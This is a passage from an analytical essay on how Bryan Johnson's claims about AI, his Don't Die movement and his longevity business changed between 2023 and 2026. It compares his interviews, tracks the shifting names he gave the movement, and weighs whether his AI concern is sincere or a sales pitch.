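Johnson gave a more useful answer in the IOL profile, where Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at Northwestern University, objected that many people lack the resources to make full use of the brains they already have. He said that he wanted an affordable product, and that the printing press also began with a privileged group before it benefited everyone. Prices do often fall, but early buyers of enhancements could use their extra intelligence, or extra centuries of life, to get so far ahead that later price cuts don't help everyone else much.

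Immortals, which launched in February 2026 with three places at $1 million a year, is a small test of this. In his launch post, Johnson said that costs would fall and that the long-term goal was the same care for everyone "regardless of income or willpower". He is right to mention willpower, since a regimen that runs by itself would help people who can't keep to one. According to TBPN Digest's *Bryan Johnson launches 'Immortals'* (2026), he also plans a free tier that would collect users' health data on a huge scale.

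For now, the gap is smaller than the price suggests. UnHerd cites an independent analysis that found people can copy the core of his programme, including exercise, sleep, diet and blood tests, for under $2,000 a year. Most of the rest of the million goes to experimental treatments. Hoffman's fear would become much more serious if one of those treatments worked.

### "I would never trust my health to an AI"

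In October 2026 Johnson sounded much more cautious. He told Mills (2026), in *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*, "I would never trust my health to an AI." He said current systems are "brilliant and dumb" and make stupid mistakes all the time.

This doesn't strictly contradict what he said in 2024. The algorithm he described to Stebbings was a fixed protocol that his team checked against his measurements. A chatbot can produce new advice every time someone asks, and nobody has checked it, so it makes sense to distrust it while obeying the protocol. Johnson also told Mills that we are in an "in-between state", so his "never" is probably about today's AI.

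But he had blurred the distinction himself. On Bankless in November 2025, he described the autonomous self as someone who measures his body, gives the data to AI and follows the protocol that comes back, although he added that Blueprint had not yet automated the whole process. Three months later, in his launch post for Immortals, he advertised "BryanAI 24/7", which Finviz's *Pay 1 million a year to not die* (2026) describes as round-the-clock AI guidance. So he is selling other people advice from the kind of system he would not trust with his own health. The most charitable explanation is that his clients also get doctors and a concierge team, who can catch the mistakes. In that case, humans are still qualified for the most important job, judging whether the machine is right.

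That job may become harder. Johnson told Mills that he has collected 4.2 billion data points on his health in five years and that no human can master them. If so, his doctors can't follow all of an AI's reasoning about the data, and will often have to try its advice and see whether his test results improve. They can check advice about sleep this way, but advice about living longer is much harder to check because the results take decades to appear.

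His larger claim about the species is weakened more. When Mills asked whether he was comfortable with a few AI executives deciding the fate of the world, he said that humans have never run things well: "We wing it." He still thinks people are unqualified, but he now says that AI isn't fit to look after even him, by his own account the most measured person in history. If he is right, it is too early to trust AI with a whole society, which nobody has measured nearly as well and whose members don't agree on what would count as good health.

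Johnson is also training AI agents on his brain and personality, though Mills doesn't say whether Kernel's recordings play any part. If his body fails, he is open to continuing as an agent, but said that "in my current mindset, I strongly prefer to continue to exist as I am". Eleven months earlier, he had told Bankless that he was "wide open on absolutely anything" about who we are and what we want. His preference is reasonable, because an agent that talks like Johnson might only be a good imitation of a man who has died. But he formed that preference with the same conscious mind that he no longer lets choose his dinner.

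## How did his framing change between 2023 and 2025, and what has he said since?

Johnson was much more cautious about AI in October 2026 than he had been in the summer of 2023. Fortune interviewed him at its technology conference that July. The interview opened with a short film in which he said the purpose of Blueprint was "aging escape velocity", the point where medicine adds years to a life faster than they pass. AI doesn't come up in the film, but Johnson told the interviewer, Alyson Shontell, that the human mind had always been the best technology for achieving objectives and that "that just changed", because AI was now better.

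Shontell then asked Johnson whether he was making money from Blueprint. Johnson said that he had wanted to do something useful for the human race since he was 21, and listed his four rules, but never said whether he was making money. When Shontell asked how AI fitted in with his mission, he said it would produce ideas as important as germ theory much more often than people had. In that answer he did not mention survival or how little we can foresee, which are now the core of his argument.

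The fourth rule in Thompson Payton's article is "don't underestimate aligning with AI", which sounds like advice for people to fit in with the machines. The full transcript confirms that Johnson used those words when he first listed the rules. At the end of the interview he went through the rules again and finished with "align with A.I." The article does misquote him elsewhere, saying he wants to "take it to the future" where the transcript has "I want a ticket to this future".

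In The Diary of a CEO's episode, released three weeks later, Johnson called Don't Die "the only objective we have" in the 21st century and said AI was the "new alpha" on the planet. The wording of the alpha remark comes from a machine summary, but what he told Shontell about AI overtaking the human mind makes it more plausible. The remark also helps explain the fourth rule, because if something stronger than us is already in charge, it makes sense for us to adapt to it.

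By March 2024 Johnson had reversed the rule, so that AI had to adapt to a standard set by people. In February, *Bryan Johnson, the tech founder spending millions to be 18 again* (Pringle, 2024) had reported that his goal was to make death optional, which is a goal about ageing. A month later, he said on 20VC that he wanted to "align AI with don't die".

He didn't mention the change. It may be smaller than it looks, because "aligning with" someone can mean reaching an agreement, and he had wanted people and AI to share goals all along. But a person could follow the 2023 rule by accepting whatever goals AI turned out to have. The 2024 rule sets a standard that AI can fail to meet, which is closer to what researchers mean by alignment. He was still using the 2024 rule in November 2025.

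He took longer to moderate his claims about AI's power. On 20VC he still said that our computational tools had exceeded our intelligence, but by October 2026 he was calling AI systems "brilliant and dumb". This change is odd, because the systems had improved enormously since 2023. Perhaps he had used them more by then and had noticed how often they get his health data wrong.

### From religion to moral philosophy

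Johnson's interest in religion as a way to organise people also goes back to his 20VC interview, where he called religion "the most durable technology in the species" because it has outlasted nation states. Stebbings asked whether it would outlast AI, and Johnson said he didn't know.

In January 2025, he told Weiss in The Free Press' *How Not to Die in 2025* that most religions are "selling a version of Don't Die". Mind Matters quotes him speaking in the same interview of people creating God in the form of superintelligence. He also predicted that people would remember the early 21st century for the birth of superintelligence and the discovery of how not to die.

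Weiss accepted the first prediction but asked Johnson what evidence he had for the second. He answered that everything people have achieved once looked improbable, which is true, but most things that never happened looked improbable too.

She then asked whether he thought he was going to die, and he said no. He explained that technology is moving so fast that the species will "either survive or die" well before he reaches his natural life expectancy, which he put at 80 to 90. This answer ties his own fate to AI more directly than anything he said in 2023.

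Later that year he went further, writing on X, "Dear humanity, I am building a religion" (quoted in Religion World's *Millionaire Bryan Johnson Launches AI-Driven ‘Religion’ to ‘Save Humanity’*). He wanted Don't Die to become the fastest-growing ideology in history and to help people through the transition into the AI era.

In an interview with MIT Technology Review, which NDTV's *Don't Die* (2025) quotes at length, Johnson explained why he founded a religion. He said advances in AI are forcing us to reimagine what it means to be human, and that a community or a lifestyle "doesn't carry enough weight or power" for that. He thought religions had the best record of organising human effort. His reason was practical, and he didn't claim a revelation. He also said that Christians and Muslims could join without giving up their faith.

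The religion had little to do with AI. Groups of eight to 12 people met every week, on the model of Alcoholics Anonymous. They began with an opening ritual and a mantra, then apologised to their bodies for harming them. Johnson was also "playing with the idea that the body is God", according to BroBible's *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever*. Such a group might help someone stop snacking late at night, but it is hard to see how it would affect what an AI company builds.

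The interviewer asked how he would make sure AI protects human life. Johnson said he was talking to many AI researchers, and that communities of AIs could learn to resolve conflicts without killing a person, an AI or the planet. This is about as close as he has come to a technical proposal. It also suggests he wants Don't Die to protect AIs as well as people. If so, he needs to say what people may do about a dangerous AI, since deleting it would presumably count as killing it.

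The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the interview in *Technology Review jumps the shark*. He complained that the magazine never asked how a new religion would do anything substantial about the risks of superintelligent AI, and that Johnson offered platitudes "in lieu of a real plan". That seems fair, because Johnson's remark about conflict resolution is more a wish than a plan. Marcus added that a man who has given himself over to an algorithm is a poor candidate to lead a resistance to AI. This misreads Johnson, who wants people and AI to share a goal and has never proposed a resistance.

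By November 2025 he had dropped the word "religion" for his own project, at least on Bankless. Hoffman affectionately called Don't Die a cult, and Johnson replied with a short history of Western thought. He said each era rests on a few beliefs and ends when the system built on them stops working. In his account, capitalism solved scarcity but led to compulsion, and democracy promised free choice to people who are now addicted to what surrounds them. With AI arriving at the same moment, he sees an opening for "a new moral philosophy" in which existence is the highest virtue.

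The new label replaced the old ones gradually. In the May interview he had said, "Existence is the virtue. Existence is the objective," combining his word from 2023 with his word from November. On Bankless he described Don't Die as perhaps the oldest idea ever articulated and his own version as "just a new framing".

He also told Bankless that Don't Die was not an effort to create immortality, ten months after telling Weiss that he didn't expect to die. The two statements are compatible, since he could expect not to die without making immortality the movement's purpose. He had also told Weiss that the human mind can't contemplate the concept of "forever".

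### The "Chernobyl moment"

Johnson told Bankless he would "only say one thing about the future". He expects AI to keep progressing until an event makes people see it as more than a way to write emails and code faster. The event could be "a Chernobyl moment" or something more benign, and there could be more than one. He thinks societies can only hold two opinions on a subject, as they did about masks and vaccines during Covid, so he predicts that people will split into "die" and "don't die". The second group, he says, will refuse to take certain risks for power, wealth or status.

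Nearly any large AI scandal could count as the moment, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. The split is also less likely than the shock, because nobody will join a side that favours dying. After an AI disaster, some people would want to stop building the systems. Others would want to build better ones quickly, as a defence or to stay ahead of a rival country. Both groups would say they were trying to keep everyone alive, and they couldn't use "Don't Die" to decide who was right.

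In February 2026, according to TBPN Digest, Johnson said that people would turn to Don't Die as AI disrupts their work, and that it would become "probably the most dominant ideology in the world very quickly". In October he told Mills that we are already "transitioning to 'Don't Die'". As evidence, he said that status may soon come from health instead of money, for example from being able to dunk a basketball at 49, which he is trying to do.

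This is a much milder event than a Chernobyl. It also restores a role for status that he seemed to reject on Bankless, where existence was to rank above profit, status and power. People who compete to be the healthiest are still competing for status. He has always been somewhat competitive in this way, though, and told Weiss that he had turned longevity into a professional sport and was its number one.

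### The business and the name

In July 2025, Johnson complained that Blueprint kept him from thinking about superintelligence. He acted on that complaint at least by looking for someone else to run the company, as Fortune's *Bryan Johnson is hiring a CEO for his company, Blueprint* (2025) reported on 24 July. Three days earlier, WIRED had published *Bryan Johnson Is Going to Die*, a long interview with him by Drummond (2025).

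If Johnson planned to leave the business behind, that had changed by November, when he told Adams on Bankless that Adams "would be our perfect customer". The only work on superintelligence he described in that interview was persuading people to value existence.

On 12 February 2026, he presented Immortals on the technology show TBPN, and Axios published *Bryan Johnson's Immortals* (2026) four days later. The company adopted the name more widely in June, though this was only roughly a renaming. In an email headed "Blueprint isn't going anywhere", Blueprint told customers that its products would stay on sale and called Immortals a new company built on the same principles.

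Johnson said the movement was "not an effort to create immortality," but three months later he had a company called Immortals. The names he chooses are partly jokes or provocations, and he sells an olive oil called Snake Oil. Still, he has little reason to complain if people now think the movement is a plan to live forever.

### What he said in October 2026

Mills interviewed Johnson shortly after several AI researchers had publicly warned of human extinction. Johnson said that nobody knows enough to say whether the future holds "utopia, dystopia or extinction", but added that humanity is "pretty resilient" and "might be able to pull this one off". He did not announce that his AI moment had come, though the interview was a good opportunity to do so.

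He has been saying the first part since 2023, and he said much the same to ARK Invest in June. The second part is calmer than before. On 20VC he had warned that if we bring superintelligence into a world busy with war and wealth, we are "probably increasing the odds that we annihilate ourselves". Little in the record explains the change. Resilience isn't very comforting, because humanity recovered from past disasters only because some people survived them.

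Johnson's hopes for AI had also become more personal. In January 2025 he expected the fate of the species to be settled within his natural lifetime. Mills later reported that Johnson believed another 30 years could be enough for him to see AI slow or reverse his ageing, even if his regimen doesn't change his lifespan much.

Later that month he gave an interview to The Telegraph. Cleave (2026), in *‘Biohacker’ Bryan Johnson*, describes him as presenting himself as a messiah-type figure, though his own words are a little more careful. He said he is "in that same lineage" as any religious figure who has tried to explain life and death and what to do about them, and he named Jesus, the Buddha and Mohammed. He thinks this is the first opening in 2,000 years for people to rethink the afterlife.

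This is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2025. In the interview that annoyed Marcus, Johnson said that other religions are "very founder-centric", and that his would be decentralised so that everybody could make it their own. Seventeen months later he was comparing himself with the founders. He may only have meant that he asks the same questions they did. But people know the movement mainly through his body, diet and social media accounts, so it was never going to be very decentralised.

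In an undated interview on X, quoted in Wisdom of Crowds' *We Shall Be as Gods*, Johnson ranks what he thinks is possible by level of ambition. He starts with founding a company, followed by founding a country, founding a religion, not dying and, at level five, "become god".

### Old concern or new sales pitch?

His names for Don't Die have changed more than its content:

| Date | Source | What Johnson called it |
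|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Fortune | "the only thing on our to-do list" |
| August 2023 | The Diary of a CEO | "the only objective we have" |
| March 2024 | 20VC | "the primary operating system of existence" |
| January 2025 | The Free Press | "the zero order priority for existence" |
| May 2025 | NDTV | a religion |
| November 2025 | Bankless | "a new moral philosophy" |
| February 2026 | TBPN Digest | a future "dominant ideology" |

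Under each name, he says that survival comes first and that AI makes the question urgent. He has also wanted the approval of people in the 25th century throughout, and told Mills he hopes they will give him "a head nod".

One explanation is that he has had the same worry for years and keeps looking for words that will make people listen. His interest in AI is older than the regimen, so he didn't invent the concern to sell supplements. Once Upon Algorithm's *Born in Time to Live* lists an essay he wrote for TechCrunch in October 2016 on how combining human and artificial intelligence would define humanity's future. He had founded Kernel that year, partly in response to AI.

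The other explanation is that he started with a health project and added AI to it later. Some evidence supports this too. He told Shontell that he had arrived at the four rules in 2023, two years after he began Blueprint, and his answer about how AI fitted in was still thin. Even on Bankless, where he said that AI was entirely the reason for what he was doing, he traced the regimen to his exhaustion as a start-up founder. He had been living on little sleep and a lot of junk food, and hired doctors to help him dig himself "out of that".

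Worries about both AI and his health probably motivated Johnson. He was worried about AI by 2016 and about his health by 2021, and in 2023 he combined them into one argument. When he says that AI is the entire reason, he is probably explaining why he continues rather than why he began.

The link between Johnson's regimen and his views on AI is still weak in places. He told Weiss that the fate of the species will be settled before he would die anyway. If so, a healthy man of 47 would probably live to see it with sleep, exercise and vegetables, without a $2 million regimen. The hope that AI will reverse his ageing in 30 years gives him a better reason to look after himself, but that is an ordinary wish to live longer and has little to do with saving humanity.

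Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, disagreed about his motives when they discussed the 2023 interview online. One who had followed him since Kernel thought the AI framing was recent, and that he might just be a rich man who is scared of dying and wants admirers. Others were pleased to hear a celebrity talk about extinction and the far future, or hoped he might one day give money to their causes. Someone also found that he had spoken at one of their conferences years before. The discussion began with an AI-written summary of the episode, so it is better evidence of how he comes across than of what he thinks.

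Johnson stands to make a lot of money if he is right that AI will soon make Don't Die the world's dominant ideology, because he owns the best-known longevity brand. He made that forecast while launching a $1 million product. He also expects companies to pay for insights from the health data that his planned free tier would collect.

But he says surprisingly little about superintelligence when selling to customers. Blueprint's email about Immortals promises measurement, scientific evidence and personalisation, along with weight-loss drugs, skin care and hair care, but doesn't mention AI. If he had added the AI argument mainly to sell products, it would probably appear there. He makes it mostly to podcast hosts, who can give him attention and influence, and he seems to want those at least as much as money.

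Johnson told Mills that he has "very complicated emotions about this business", because he started it to help people and would rather just help them, but needs a company to do it. He was also candid about his industry. Asked which longevity treatments are snake oil, he said, "Basically everything on social media," and when Mills pointed out that this included him, he agreed that most things don't work. These admissions make him easier to trust about his motives, but he still has a conflict of interest because he profits when people who worry about AI decide that the answer is to look after their bodies.
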